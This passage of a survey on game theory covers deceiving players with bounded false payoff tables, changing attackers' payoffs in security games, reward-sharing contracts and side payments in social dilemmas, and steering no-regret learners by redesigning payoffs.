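For each v the problem is a linear program. Step 3 is needed because a victim who can guarantee v might be able to guarantee more with another strategy, and would then prefer that one. At the highest possible v nothing better exists, so y really is a security strategy. In fact one linear program could find this v directly, since v enters the constraints linearly. (The printed algorithm also sets the search interval only once, before it goes through the rows, so a working version has to reset the interval or reuse the v it has found.)

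The method is this fast because it considers only the lies that make the game look as good to the victim as the budget allows. Such a lie is optimal in the example of the two servers, but in general the deceiver may do better with one that makes the game look less good.

Gould and Vamvoudakis tested both methods on 100 random games with five actions per player. They measured how far the deceiver's loss fell below the honest value of the game. This reduction grew with the budget for both methods and was consistently larger with the exact program. In a second test, with ten games of each size, the exact program's running time rose so quickly with game size that they consider it impractical for large games.

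Binary search stops slightly short of the highest v, so the victim may have a better strategy than the one computed, which makes the results look slightly too good. Gould and Vamvoudakis therefore also calculate a guaranteed saving, the smallest the deceiver could get from any strategy a rational victim might choose. The correction matters most when the budget is small. These tests show how well the methods find lies, but not whether real attackers would fall for them, because the victims in the tests follow the model by construction.

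### Why a wary victim behaves like a trusting one

Gould and Vamvoudakis consider a wary victim who knows the budget and knows that the announced table may be false. This victim maximises their worst-case payoff over every combination of lie and action the deceiver might have chosen. They choose exactly the same strategies as a victim who believes the announcement.

For a given strategy y, the worst case is that the deceiver has overstated the victim's payoffs in one row by Δ in every column, and then plays that row. The budget allows this, because each column contains only one change of size Δ. The victim then gets Δ less than the announced table suggests, whatever y is. More formally, the most that a lie can cost the victim is

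max over D of xᵀDy = Δ × (largest probability in x).

This is largest when the deceiver plays a single row, and a single row is also the worst reply to y in the announced table. The wary victim therefore maximises the announced guarantee minus Δ. Because Δ is constant, this leads to the same choice as maximising the announced guarantee.

In the two-server example, the wary attacker calculates a worst case of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is exactly what they get. They know they may be losing 1 to deception, but no other strategy has a better worst case.

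### The result depends on the norm

The wary victim's loss is constant because the budget applies to each of the victim's actions separately. Under other norms a lie about one action uses up budget that the deceiver could have spent on lies about the others, and the victim can benefit from mixing. Repeating the calculation for the six norms gives:

| Budget of Δ on | Victim's greatest loss from the lie | Do wary and trusting victims always act alike? |
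|---|---|---|
| Induced 1-norm | Δ | Yes |
| Max norm | Δ | Yes |
| L1 norm | Δ × largest probability in y | No |
| Induced infinity-norm | Δ × largest probability in y | No |
| Frobenius norm | Δ × √(sum of all y_j²) | No |
| Spectral norm | Δ × √(sum of all y_j²) | No |

Suppose that, according to the announcement, action A gives the victim 10 and action B gives 9, whatever the deceiver does. A trusting victim chooses A. If the lie can have a Frobenius norm of up to 5, a victim who always chooses A may get only 5. A victim who chooses A with probability p gets at least

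9 + p − 5√(p² + (1 − p)²),

which is largest at p = 4/7, where it equals 6. The wary victim gives up part of A's apparent advantage because the deceiver cannot fully misstate both actions at once.

In *Quantum Deception*, Reppas, Wadi and colleagues (2025) extend the model to games in which players act on quantum systems, and prove that wary and trusting victims act alike there too. They say their proof works for any induced p-norm, a family that includes the induced 1-norm, the spectral norm and the induced infinity-norm. The result does not hold for all of these norms on ordinary payoff matrices, as the table shows. In their model, an ordinary game's payoffs are all on the diagonal of one large matrix, and every induced p-norm of a diagonal matrix equals its largest absolute entry. If the lie is diagonal too, their budget is therefore the same as a max-norm budget on the original payoff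 matrix, for which the result holds.

### What the victim knows

The wary victim is assumed to know Δ. This assumption is harmless with an induced 1-norm budget, because Δ then affects the victim's expected payoff but not their strategy. With a Frobenius budget, Δ can affect the strategy too. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 9, a victim who knows that Δ is at most 1 should always choose A, but one who thinks Δ is 5 should choose B with probability 3/7.

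The assumption that Δ is the same for every action matters more. Real attackers probably find some payoffs easier to check than others, such as those of a well-known public server. If the deceiver can misstate the payoffs of action j by up to Δ_j, the victim's worst-case loss is the average of these limits, weighted by y. A wary victim will then favour actions whose payoffs are hard to misstate, and a deceiver who expects the victim to act like a trusting one will mispredict the victim's choices.

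The wary victim also draws no conclusions from the announcement. Gould and Vamvoudakis argue that the false table gives the victim no usable information about the true one, which is right for a victim who cares only about the worst case. But an attacker who knew that this defender always overstates the payoffs for "guard A" by the full budget of 1 could subtract 1 from them, recover the true table and attack each server half the time.

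*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) studies an attacker who does draw such conclusions. The defender has private information and can mislead the attacker only through where it places its guards. In one example, one type of defender first guards asset 0 with probability 0.71 and the other type with probability 0.16. An attacker who sees the guard there updates its beliefs to 53% for the first type and 47% for the second, which makes both assets look equally attractive. The defender gains even though the attacker reasons correctly throughout, because the defender does best when the attacker is undecided at that point.

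The deceiver takes a risk. Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that lying does not help a deceiver who wants a guarantee against every possible victim, since the victim might play the true equilibrium strategy. In the example, a defender who doesn't lie can hold the average loss to 2, but one who lies and always guards A loses 4 if the attacker ignores the announcement and attacks B.

### Ties

If the announced game has several security strategies, Gould and Vamvoudakis assume that the victim picks the one that is best for the deceiver. This assumption can make a useless lie look perfect, although it is standard in models where one player moves first, partly because without it there may always be a better lie and so no best one.

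Suppose the defender of the two servers has a budget of 4 and announces that the attacker gets 2 in every case. Every strategy is then a security strategy for the attacker. The model assumes that the attacker always attacks A, so the defender can guard A and lose nothing. If the attacker tosses a coin instead, the defender loses 2, the same as without any lie. The defender could also use the same budget to claim that the attacker gets 4 more whenever the guard is at A. Attacking A is then the attacker's only security strategy, so the defender doesn't have to rely on a favourable choice. The optimisation program ranks the two lies equally, so a deceiver should check for ties before using its answer.

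### Changing an attacker's real payoffs

A defender can also make real changes to the attacker's payoffs, and then it doesn't matter whether the attacker is gullible. A nature reserve, for example, can raise the fine for poaching in some areas. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing the Game to Play*, combine such changes with the choice of where to place guards. There are n sites, and the defender guards site i with probability c_i. The attacker observes these probabilities and attacks the site with the highest expected payoff,

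c_i P_i + (1 − c_i) R_i,

where R_i is the reward for a successful attack and P_i the penalty for getting caught. If sites tie, the attacker chooses the one that the defender prefers.

The defender has a fixed budget for changing the rewards and penalties. Shi and colleagues prefer a budget to subtracting the cost of the changes from the defender's payoff. They reason that the defender may change the payoffs once and then face many attacks, so it is unclear how to weigh that cost against the payoff from a single attack.

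The defender cannot prevent the attack but can try to draw the attacker to a site that is well guarded or whose loss would do little harm. Shi and colleagues prove that the defender should only ever make one site more attractive and the others less attractive. The defender has to choose the guards and the payoffs together, because the effect of a payoff change depends on c_i, the probability that site i is guarded. The attacker receives the reward only if the site is unguarded, so changing the reward by 1 shifts the attacker's expected payoff by 1 − c_i, while changing the penalty by 1 shifts it by c_i. If both changes count equally toward the total change in payoffs, changing the reward is therefore better at any site guarded less than half the time.

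An example with two sites shows how the form of the budget matters. The attacker gets 2 for a successful attack at either site and −2 if caught. The defender has one guard, who is on duty half the time. The defender wants the attack to happen at site 1 with the guard present as often as possible.

| Budget | Best change | Probability that site 1 is guarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 |
| L1: total change of 1 | Lower the reward at site 2 to 1 | 0.36 |
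| Max norm: 1 for each payoff | Site 1 pays 3 or −1, site 2 pays 1 or −3 | 0.50 |
| One penalty, changed by any amount | Make the penalty at site 2 enormous | Just under 0.50 |

In each case the guard spends as much time at site 1 as possible while keeping site 1 no worse for the attacker than site 2. The max-norm budget achieves more than the L1 budget here, but it also allows a total change of 4.

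**L1 budgets** are the hardest to handle. The attacker's expected payoff contains products of the guarding probabilities and the changed payoffs, and the defender chooses both. This makes the problem non-convex, so an ordinary solver can get stuck at a local optimum. Shi and colleagues solve one problem for each site that might be attacked. They restrict payoff changes to multiples of a fixed step, which lets a mixed-integer program handle the products. The loss from rounding is at most proportional to the step size.

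To save time, their algorithm first computes bounds on how good each site could be. The lower bound comes from spending the whole budget on making that site more attractive, and the upper bound from assuming that the defender can spend the whole budget again on every site. The algorithm then discards any site whose upper bound is below the best lower bound found so far. It solved problems with hundreds of sites in a few minutes. A general-purpose solver without any guarantee did almost as well in practice.

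If the budget is smaller than every reward and penalty and all changes cost the same, the defender never needs to change the payoffs at more than two sites, the one under attack and one other. The algorithm can then try every pair of sites, dividing the budget between the two in small steps.

The defender can sometimes do better than spending the whole budget on the site where it wants the attack. In the example with two sites, raising the reward at site 1 to 3 lets the guard be there with probability 0.33, while lowering the reward at site 2 instead allows 0.36. Site 2 has a guard less often, so a change in its reward has more effect. Shi and colleagues try to illustrate this with nine sites, but moving half the budget from the first site to the second, as they propose, lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.37. The loss from spending everything on the one site is usually small, and averaged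 0.39% in their random games.

**Max-norm budgets** make the problem much easier to solve. They arise when a national authority sets a range for each fine and local agencies choose within it. Shi and colleagues allow a different range for each payoff. The defender considers each site in turn as the one to be attacked. Since changing one payoff doesn't reduce the budget for the others, the defender can make that site's reward and penalty as favourable to the attacker as the ranges allow, and those of all other sites as unfavourable. Only the ordinary problem of placing the guards then remains. The total time is at most proportional to n² log n.

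**Budgets that count changes** suit a reserve that can declare a few areas core zones with much harsher penalties. The defender may change the penalties at up to B sites by any amount. If rewards were also free to change, the defender could make one site irresistible and put all the guards there. An enormous penalty deters the attacker even if a guard is rarely present, so it effectively removes the site from the game. The defender either uses all B changes to remove sites, or uses B − 1 to remove sites and the last to abolish the penalty at the site where the attack should happen.

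The algorithm must still choose which sites to remove. Shi and colleagues reduce this choice to finding a subset of items with the highest weighted average, a problem that a known method solves quickly. The algorithm repeats this step for each possible attacked site and each possible group of tempting sites, so its running time is at most proportional to n³.

Choosing the sites one at a time can leave the defender much worse off than choosing them together. In one of the paper's examples, with three sites and two changes, the best plan removes two sites and puts the guard at the third, which gives the defender a payoff of 10. The step-by-step method starts by removing a penalty, because that helps most at first, and ends with a payoff of 0.476. Managers of a reserve could make the same mistake if they declared core zones one by one, each time choosing the area with the largest immediate benefit.

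## Players who share or transfer their payoffs

Players can also change the payoffs themselves, without an outsider's money or deception, by agreeing before they play to share their earnings or by promising to pay each other for particular actions. These transfers leave the total payoff at each outcome the same, so they can make everybody better off only if another outcome has a higher total than the one the players would otherwise reach, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

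### Sharing a fixed part of every payoff

Willis, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study contracts in which each player gives away a fixed proportion of their earnings. They apply these contracts to social dilemmas, which they define as games where cooperating always raises the group's total payoff, each player may still gain by defecting, and everyone prefers all players cooperating to all players defecting. One example is a forest where each villager profits from cutting more trees than the forest can sustain. A villager who gives the others part of their timber and receives part of the others' timber has less reason to cut too much.

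Suppose both players of the running Prisoner's Dilemma keep a share s of their own payoff and give the rest to the other. Defecting against a cooperator raises a player's own payoff by 2 and lowers the other's by 3. After sharing, the player keeps only s of the gain and bears 1 − s of the loss, so cooperating is at least as good if

2s ≤ 3(1 − s), or s ≤ 3/5.

Against a defector, defecting gains 1 and costs the other player 4, which gives the weaker condition s ≤ 4/5. Each player can therefore keep at most 3/5. At that share the table becomes:

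| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player who keeps 3/5 of their payoff and faces a cooperator is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Keeping less than 3/5 makes cooperation strictly dominant. If both players cooperate, each gives the other 1.2, so the transfers cancel out.

In the limit, Polevoy and Dziubiński's tolls produce the same payoff table, because a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. But somebody must observe who defected to enforce a toll, whereas a sharing contract only requires the players to know each other's earnings.

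Willis and colleagues define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of their payoffs that all players can keep when they divide the rest equally among the others. A low level means that individual and group interests differ greatly. With n players, the level is never below 1/n, because players who each keep 1/n all receive the average payoff and so want the total to be as high as possible. Unlike the L1 norm, the level stays the same if all payoffs double, but it requires the players to value money equally.

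Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, an older measure, is the smallest multiple of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's payoff to make the best outcome an equilibrium. In the running example it is 2, since 3 + 2 × 6 equals 5 + 2 × 5. Willis and colleagues point out that this approach leaves the source of the extra money unexplained.

### Who should give to whom

With three or more players, dividing the shared part equally can be wasteful. A more general contract uses a transfer matrix T, whose entry t_ij is the share of player i's payoff that goes to player j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entries are the shares that the players keep. If the original payoffs are r_1, …, r_n, player i ends up with

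t_1i r_1 + t_2i r_2 + … + t_ni r_n.

(The printed formula multiplies the payoffs by T itself, which uses rows where it needs columns, but the paper's algorithm correctly uses the columns.)

The general self-interest level comes from the matrix that makes cooperation dominant and maximizes the smallest share any player keeps. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, it is again 3/5, because one player can keep more than 3/5 only if the other keeps less.

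Willis and colleagues compare two games with three players. In both, a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates creates a benefit of 3 for others. In the first game, the other two players get 1.5 each. In the second, the whole benefit goes to the next player in a circle. Suppose each player keeps a share s of their own payoff and divides the rest equally between the other two. A player who cooperates then gives up s and gets back 3(1 − s)/2. These amounts are equal when s is 3/5, so the level is 3/5 in both games.

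In the second game the players can do better by giving only to the person whose cooperation benefits them:

| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From player 1** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **From player 2** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| **From player 3** | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Player 1's cooperation earns player 2 an extra 3, and player 1 receives a quarter of that, or 0.75. Defecting would earn player 1 an extra 1, of which they would keep three quarters, also 0.75. The general level is therefore 3/4. Under equal division, each player also gives part of their payoff to a player whose action doesn't affect them, which does nothing to encourage cooperation.

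No such saving is possible in the first game. Player i cooperates only if the share they keep is at most 1.5 times the sum of the shares they receive from the other two. Adding up this condition for all three players shows that the kept shares total at most 1.8, an average of at most 3/5. So however the players direct their transfers, at least one of them must keep 3/5 or less.

### Computing the level, and larger games

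A linear program finds the best matrix by maximising a number z such that every diagonal entry is at least z, every row adds up to 1, and no player prefers to defect, whatever actions the others choose. The original payoffs are known numbers, so all these conditions are linear in the shares. With n players there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions on defection. Willis and colleagues used a laptop to solve a game with 8 players in 0.02 seconds and one with 17 in 86 seconds, and each extra player roughly tripled the time. The payoff table also becomes unmanageable, since a game with 30 players has about 30 billion payoffs.

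For some regular games they found formulas instead. The figures below follow from these games' payoffs for ten players, if cooperating with somebody gives them 3 and defecting against them gains 1, with both amounts scaled by how strongly the two players affect each other:

| Who benefits from a player's cooperation | Share kept with equal division | Share kept with the best pattern |
|---|---|---|
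| Only the next player in a circle | 25% | 75% |
| Everybody equally | 25% | 25% |
| Everybody in a circle, half as much with each step away | 25% | 44% |
| A tycoon benefits from all the others, and they benefit from the tycoon | 25% | 25% |

As the number of players grows, the level under equal division falls towards zero in all four games. The best pattern keeps it at 75% in the first game. In the third game, the level under the best pattern falls only towards 3/7 (about 42.9%), and in large groups giving to two immediate neighbours is enough. So a large group isn't necessarily hard to organise if each member depends mainly on a few others.

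The tycoon is a bottleneck, because persuading nine people to cooperate means giving each of them 1/12 of the tycoon's payoff, which leaves the tycoon a quarter. The others each need to give the tycoon only 1/12 in return. But anyone who keeps more than a quarter of their own payoff will defect, so they must each give the other two thirds to somebody else, although nobody needs it as an incentive.

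The method also works for games with no evident pattern. In a three-player example, the level is 0.364 with equal division and 0.487 with the best matrix. The first player is the hardest to persuade, because in one situation it can gain 7 by defecting while the other two lose 4 each. Under equal division, preventing this defection requires 7s ≤ 4(1 − s), so s is at most 4/11. In the best matrix, the second and third players each send 43% of their payoff to the first and only 9% to each other.

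### What a sharing contract leaves open

The contract that lets players keep the most may not seem fair. Willis and colleagues take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, and triple the first player's payoffs, so that mutual cooperation pays 9 and 3. Each player can then keep half of their own payoff. The first needs to give the second only 1/18 of their payoff as an incentive to cooperate, but if the first kept any of the remaining 4/9, they would be tempted to defect again. If the second player receives that 4/9, both end up with 6. They suggest that a "lawyer" could instead collect this surplus and return it to players who cooperated, for example so that they end up with 8 and 4.

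Unlike fixed shares, the lawyer's payments depend on the players' actions. Such payments may let the players keep everything they earn from mutual cooperation, as Polevoy and Dziubiński's tolls do. The self-interest level therefore measures what fixed shares can achieve and is not a limit on all agreements.

Another difficulty arises when the best outcome requires players to act differently. In a variant of the first three-player game, everybody loses 1 if all three choose the same action, so the total is highest when exactly one defects. Equal division with a kept share of 3/5 makes all three such outcomes equilibria, but the players still have to coordinate on one. If they choose the defector in advance, an unequal contract can make the chosen outcome dominant, and the smallest kept share falls to 3/11. The defector then gets about 1.1 while the others get almost 3 each, so the players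 may argue about who defects.

Players may also refuse to sign a contract. In Chicken, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player who expects the other to cooperate without a contract can get 4 by refusing to sign and defecting, but only 3 by signing.

### Paying each other to cooperate

Players can also make separate offers instead of signing a joint contract. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) describes Hal Varian's compensation mechanism, in which each player first makes a binding offer to pay the other a certain amount for cooperating. Both players then see the offers and play the game.

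In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, each player should offer exactly 2. A smaller offer leaves the other player better off defecting against a cooperator, and a larger one wastes money. If both offer 2, the payments cancel out when both cooperate, and a lone defector pays 2 to the cooperator. This gives the same table as when the players keep 3/5 of their payoffs. Neither player can gain by changing their offer, as long as players cooperate when they are indifferent.

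This seems to support the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people who can bargain freely and without cost will reach an efficient outcome. But the mechanism only lets each player offer to pay the other for cooperating.

### When players can promise anything

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) removes this restriction. Its players announce promises at the same time, and a promise can depend on any combination of actions, including the promiser's own. Jackson and Wilkie find that such promises do not always lead to an efficient outcome, even though everybody knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing and courts enforce them.

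Their argument applies to the running Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the column player offers 2 for the row player's cooperation, as before. The row player, however, promises the column player 1.1 for each player who cooperates, including the row player. The table becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| **Row defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

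The row player's promise to pay an extra 1.1 for cooperating commits it to defecting, because defection is now strictly dominant. The column player can see this and cooperates, which yields 1.1 instead of 1. The row player gets 3.9 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, while the total payoff falls from 6 to 5.

Jackson and Wilkie's general test uses what they call a player's solo payoff, the most the player could secure if nobody else could make promises. In this game it is 4, because a lone defector gets 5 and has to pay the other player about 1 to cooperate. A player can always cancel the opponent's promise by promising to pay the same amount back, and then add the promises they would have made alone. An outcome is therefore stable only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. The two solo payoffs add up to 8, but no outcome has a total above 6, so no pair of definite promises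 is an equilibrium. Any equilibrium must involve randomising over promises.

A small change in the payoffs can reverse this conclusion. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, each solo payoff would be 3, and Jackson and Wilkie show that the players could support mutual cooperation. A symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma can pass the test only if a player gains no more by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector. The running game fails because these gains are 2 and 1.

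Promises can even spoil a good equilibrium. In one example, the best equilibrium gives each player 2, but each player can use promises to secure an outcome that gives that player 3 and the other nothing. These solo payoffs add up to 6, more than any outcome provides, so the good equilibrium does not survive.

The form of competition matters for firms too. Two firms that compete on price can sustain the monopoly price through promises to each other. Each promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts the rival. Suppose instead that they compete on quantity, production costs nothing, and a is the highest price any customer would pay. Each firm can then secure a profit of at least a²/5 on its own. The monopoly profit is only a²/4, which is too little to give both firms that much.

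With three or more players, promises work much better. A player can commit to cooperating by promising to pay each of the others a large sum M if it defects. With two other players, one of them would have to pay back 2M to cancel this commitment but would receive only M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of the original game then survives, and that players can support any outcome at which all of them do at least as well as in some pure equilibrium. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a neutral third party who holds their deposits. This works only if nobody colludes. If the third party teamed up with one player, they could cancel the other's promises, just as one player can in a two-player game.

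### Small promises over many rounds

The row player in the example profits by making a large promise that the other player cannot answer before they play the game. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, remove this opportunity by having players make small promises over many rounds. In each round, a player's new promises can total at most a small amount δ for any outcome. Players can promise money to each other or promise to burn it. They then vote, and another round follows only if everybody agrees. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far.

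In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, let δ be 0.1. In each round, both players promise to burn another 0.1 if they defect alone. After 20 rounds, a lone defector's payoff has fallen from 5 to 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The players then stop, cooperate and burn nothing. If either player departs from the plan earlier, the other votes to stop and both defect. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout, because a player who leaves it loses 1 and no single round can change a payoff by more than 0.2 in total. A player who tries to exploit the process therefore gets at most 1 instead of 3.

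Burning suits this game better than paying the other player. If a lone defector paid the cooperator more than 1, mutual defection would no longer be an equilibrium, and the players could no longer use it as a threat.

Gradual promises can also divide the gains more evenly. In one of Geffner and colleagues' examples, the original equilibrium gives both players 0, while another outcome gives the first player 10 and the second −3. Any other combination of actions gives each player −2. With a single round of promises, the first player would offer only about 1, just enough to stop the second from deviating, and the second would get −2. With a limit of 1 per round, the first player can promise 1 more in each of six rounds, leaving the first with 4 and the second with 3. If the first player stops early, both return to the original equilibrium and get 0.

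The main theorem covers every finite game with a suitable starting equilibrium. For some small enough δ, the players can reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that gives each of them strictly more than that equilibrium does. If they can only burn money, they can reach any outcome that gives everyone strictly more than the equilibrium without a transfer.

The starting equilibrium must be non-degenerate, which for a pure equilibrium means strict. For a mixed equilibrium, the conditions are similar to those in Wu and colleagues' test for uniqueness. Non-degeneracy ensures that after a small change to the game there is still an equilibrium with similar payoffs. Without it, one player may be able to remove the threat in a single round. In Geffner and colleagues' counterexample, both players get 5 at the original equilibrium and could get 6 each elsewhere. But each is indifferent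 between staying and switching, so the first player can destroy the equilibrium with tiny promises, end the process and get 9, leaving the second with 2.

The result makes cooperation an equilibrium, but not the only one. In the running example, it is also an equilibrium for both players to vote to stop immediately and defect. Even after 20 successful rounds, mutual defection remains an equilibrium and defection remains the cautious choice. Geffner and colleagues argue that players with aligned interests tend to avoid bad outcomes, and that these outcomes can't be much worse than the original equilibrium because any player can stop after the first round. The number of rounds may be a greater practical obstacle, since it grows in proportion to 1/δ and the δ from the general proof is probably far smaller than most games need. The theorem also assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs, and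 the paper leaves private information as an open problem.

### Experiments with offers

Andreoni and Varian tested the compensation mechanism in 1999 with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid the two players 6 and 7, and mutual defection paid them 3 and 4. According to Charness and colleagues, the cooperation rate rose from 26% without offers to 50% with them. In that game, offers one unit above the minimum make cooperation strictly dominant for both players.

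Charness and colleagues chose three games in which suitable offers make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. They ran nine sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each with 16 students recruited for having high grades or majoring in mathematics or science. Participants played 25 periods with changing partners. For each game, two sessions allowed offers and one did not.

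| Game | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian's game | 26% | 50% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 1 | 16% | 54% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 2 | 18% | 68% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 3 | 11% | 43% |

Offers clearly increased cooperation, but many players still defected. About two thirds of the pairs of offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points more common when the offers were only just large enough to do this, leaving at least one player indifferent, than when they were too small. It was another 18 to 38 points more common when both players strictly preferred to cooperate if the other did. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the offers of exactly 2 that the theory predicts may therefore not reliably produce cooperation, because they leave both players indifferent.

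Players also responded to features of the offers that are irrelevant in the theory. They cooperated more when the other player offered them more, but how much they themselves had to pay made no significant difference. Equal offers worked particularly well. In game 1, when the offers made cooperating strictly better for each player if the other cooperated, both players cooperated in 94% of the 17 cases with equal offers. The rate was 65% when unequal offers brought the players' payoffs from cooperation closer together and 60% when unequal offers moved those payoffs further apart.

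The experiments do not test Jackson and Wilkie's objection, because participants could pay only for the other player's cooperation and could not commit themselves to defecting. Within that limit, Charness and colleagues consider the mechanism effective enough to worry that two firms could use the same offers to collude in restricting output. They therefore advise legislators to make sure that such side contracts are illegal.

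## Players who learn and designers who must learn

Participants in Charness and colleagues' study played for 25 periods, and programs that bid for advertising space may play much the same game millions of times. Such players don't have to work out an equilibrium, because they can try their actions, see what they earn and repeat what works. A designer who steers them has to bear the cost of the rounds in which they are still learning, and may have to learn their payoffs too.

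### Regret

A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff that the best single action would have earned if played every round, minus what the player earned. Suppose the opponent in the running Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates in 60 rounds and defects in 40, and the player always cooperates. The player earns 180. Defecting every time would have earned 60 × 5 + 40 × 1 = 340, so the regret is 160, or 1.6 per round. The comparison holds the opponent's actions fixed, although constant defection might have changed them.

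A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. EXP3.P is one algorithm that achieves this using only the player's own payoffs. It estimates what each action would have earned so far and chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with these estimates. It also tries every action at random now and then. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, so after 100 times as many rounds the average regret is about a tenth as large.

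The play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but may not reach a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a lottery over outcomes that no player would give up in advance for a fixed action, and a game can have many of them. But if one action is better than all others by at least g in every round, a player's regret grows by at least g each time they choose another action. A player whose total regret is at most R therefore chooses other actions at most R/g times.

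### Changing everything except the target

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) uses this fact to steer players to any chosen combination of actions. The designer can fine players as well as reward them, and its cost in each round is the size of the payoff change at the outcome played. The designer therefore leaves the payoffs at the target unchanged and makes the target strictly dominant by changing the other payoffs.

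Suppose d of the M players choose their target action, and player i's original payoff at the target is u_i. The new payoff is

u_i + (1 − d/M)ρ for a player who chooses the target action, and

u_i − (d/M)ρ for a player who doesn't.

At the target, d = M and the payoff is still u_i. A player who switches to the target action gains (1 − 1/M)ρ, whatever the others do. The number ρ must be small enough to keep all payoffs within the allowed range. If an original payoff already favours the target more strongly than the formula does, the designer can leave it unchanged.

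In the running Prisoner's Dilemma with ρ = 1, this gives:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0 → 3.5, 5 → 2.5 |
| **Row defects** | 5 → 2.5, 0 → 3.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now better by at least 0.5. The formula is simple but doesn't give the smallest change. Raising the lone cooperator's payoff to only 1.5 would give the same minimum advantage, and the designer's cost when exactly one player defects would be 4 instead of 6.

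Each player departs from the target at most R/g times, so at most MR/g rounds contain a departure. If each of these costs the designer at most c, then

total cost ≤ c × M × R/g.

Only R depends on the number of rounds, so the total cost grows no faster than the players' regret. In the table above, c is 6, M is 2 and g is 0.5. If each player's expected regret is at most 2√T, the expected total cost is at most 48√T, which is 0.48 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.048 per round over a million.

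The result depends on how the designer pays and on the use of fines. A designer who had to pay for the whole table in every round would pay 12 each time, however well the players behaved. With rewards alone, the designer would pay 4 whenever both players cooperate.

### A target payoff at the edge of the allowed range

For the method to work, the designer must be able to lower the payoffs of other actions below the target payoff. Suppose the designer wants the row player of rock-paper-scissors to choose rock and the column player to choose paper, and all payoffs must stay between −1 and 1. The row player already gets −1 at the target, and no fine can lower the payoff of another action below that. To make rock strictly better against paper, the designer has to raise the row player's target payoff, and so has to change the payoffs even when both players choose the target actions.

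Ma and colleagues solve this by raising the target payoff at first and gradually withdrawing the increase. In round t the players face a weighted average of two games. In one of them the target is strictly dominant and pays, for example, 0. In the other, every outcome pays what the target originally paid. The weight on the game with the dominant target is

w_t = t^(α + ε − 1),

where the players' regret grows like T^α and the designer chooses ε between 0 and 1 − α. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the row player's payoff at the target is 0 in the first round, −0.75 in round 1,000 and −0.96 in round 10 million.

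The designer must not withdraw the increase too quickly. The target's advantage is smallest in the last round, at g × w_T, so N departures from the target add at least N × g × w_T to a player's regret. Since regret grows like T^α, N can grow no faster than T^(1 − ε). The total cost of raising the target payoff is proportional to T^(α + ε), so a larger ε means fewer departures but a higher cost. For α = 0.5, the two balance at ε = 0.25, and both then grow like T^(3/4). Halving the average cost then takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times when the target payoff is away from the edge.

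A payoff of −0.75 has no meaning in a game of wins, draws and losses. The designer can replace it with a random result that has the same average, here a loss with probability 7/8 and a win with probability 1/8. In simulations this worked almost as well as the exact payoffs. Ma and colleagues expect players to find such results less suspicious. But the random results don't generally keep the game zero-sum, so two players who compared results might find that they had both won.

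### How quickly simulated players learn

Ma and colleagues tested their designs on four games with players who used EXP3.P. The figures are averages of five runs:

| Game and target | Target played, 10,000 rounds | Target played, 10 million rounds | Cost per round, 10,000 rounds | Cost per round, 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players all volunteer | 60% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Two farmers graze 10 sheep each | 41% | 98% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
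| Two prisoners both stay silent | 85% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Rock against paper, with ε = 0.3 | 34% | 88% | 1.7 | 0.40 |

The costs are in each game's own units, so they can't be compared between rows. The farmers share a pasture, and the price of a sheep falls as they graze more sheep. In equilibrium each farmer grazes 12 sheep and earns about 29.4, compared with about 31.6 at the target. The farmers probably learn more slowly than the prisoners because they have 16 actions to try instead of two.

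A computer program can quickly play ten thousand rounds, but few people will ever play a game that often. The method also works just as well for a designer with bad intentions. In their example, Ma and colleagues imagine a mafia boss who wants two prisoners to stay silent. If two players use no-regret learning to find the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, a designer can make them believe that an arbitrary pair of actions is the equilibrium.

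### Steering with rewards alone

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, consider a designer who can only reward players and wants them to reach an outcome that is already an equilibrium. They ask how much reward the designer must offer to steer every possible no-regret learner there.

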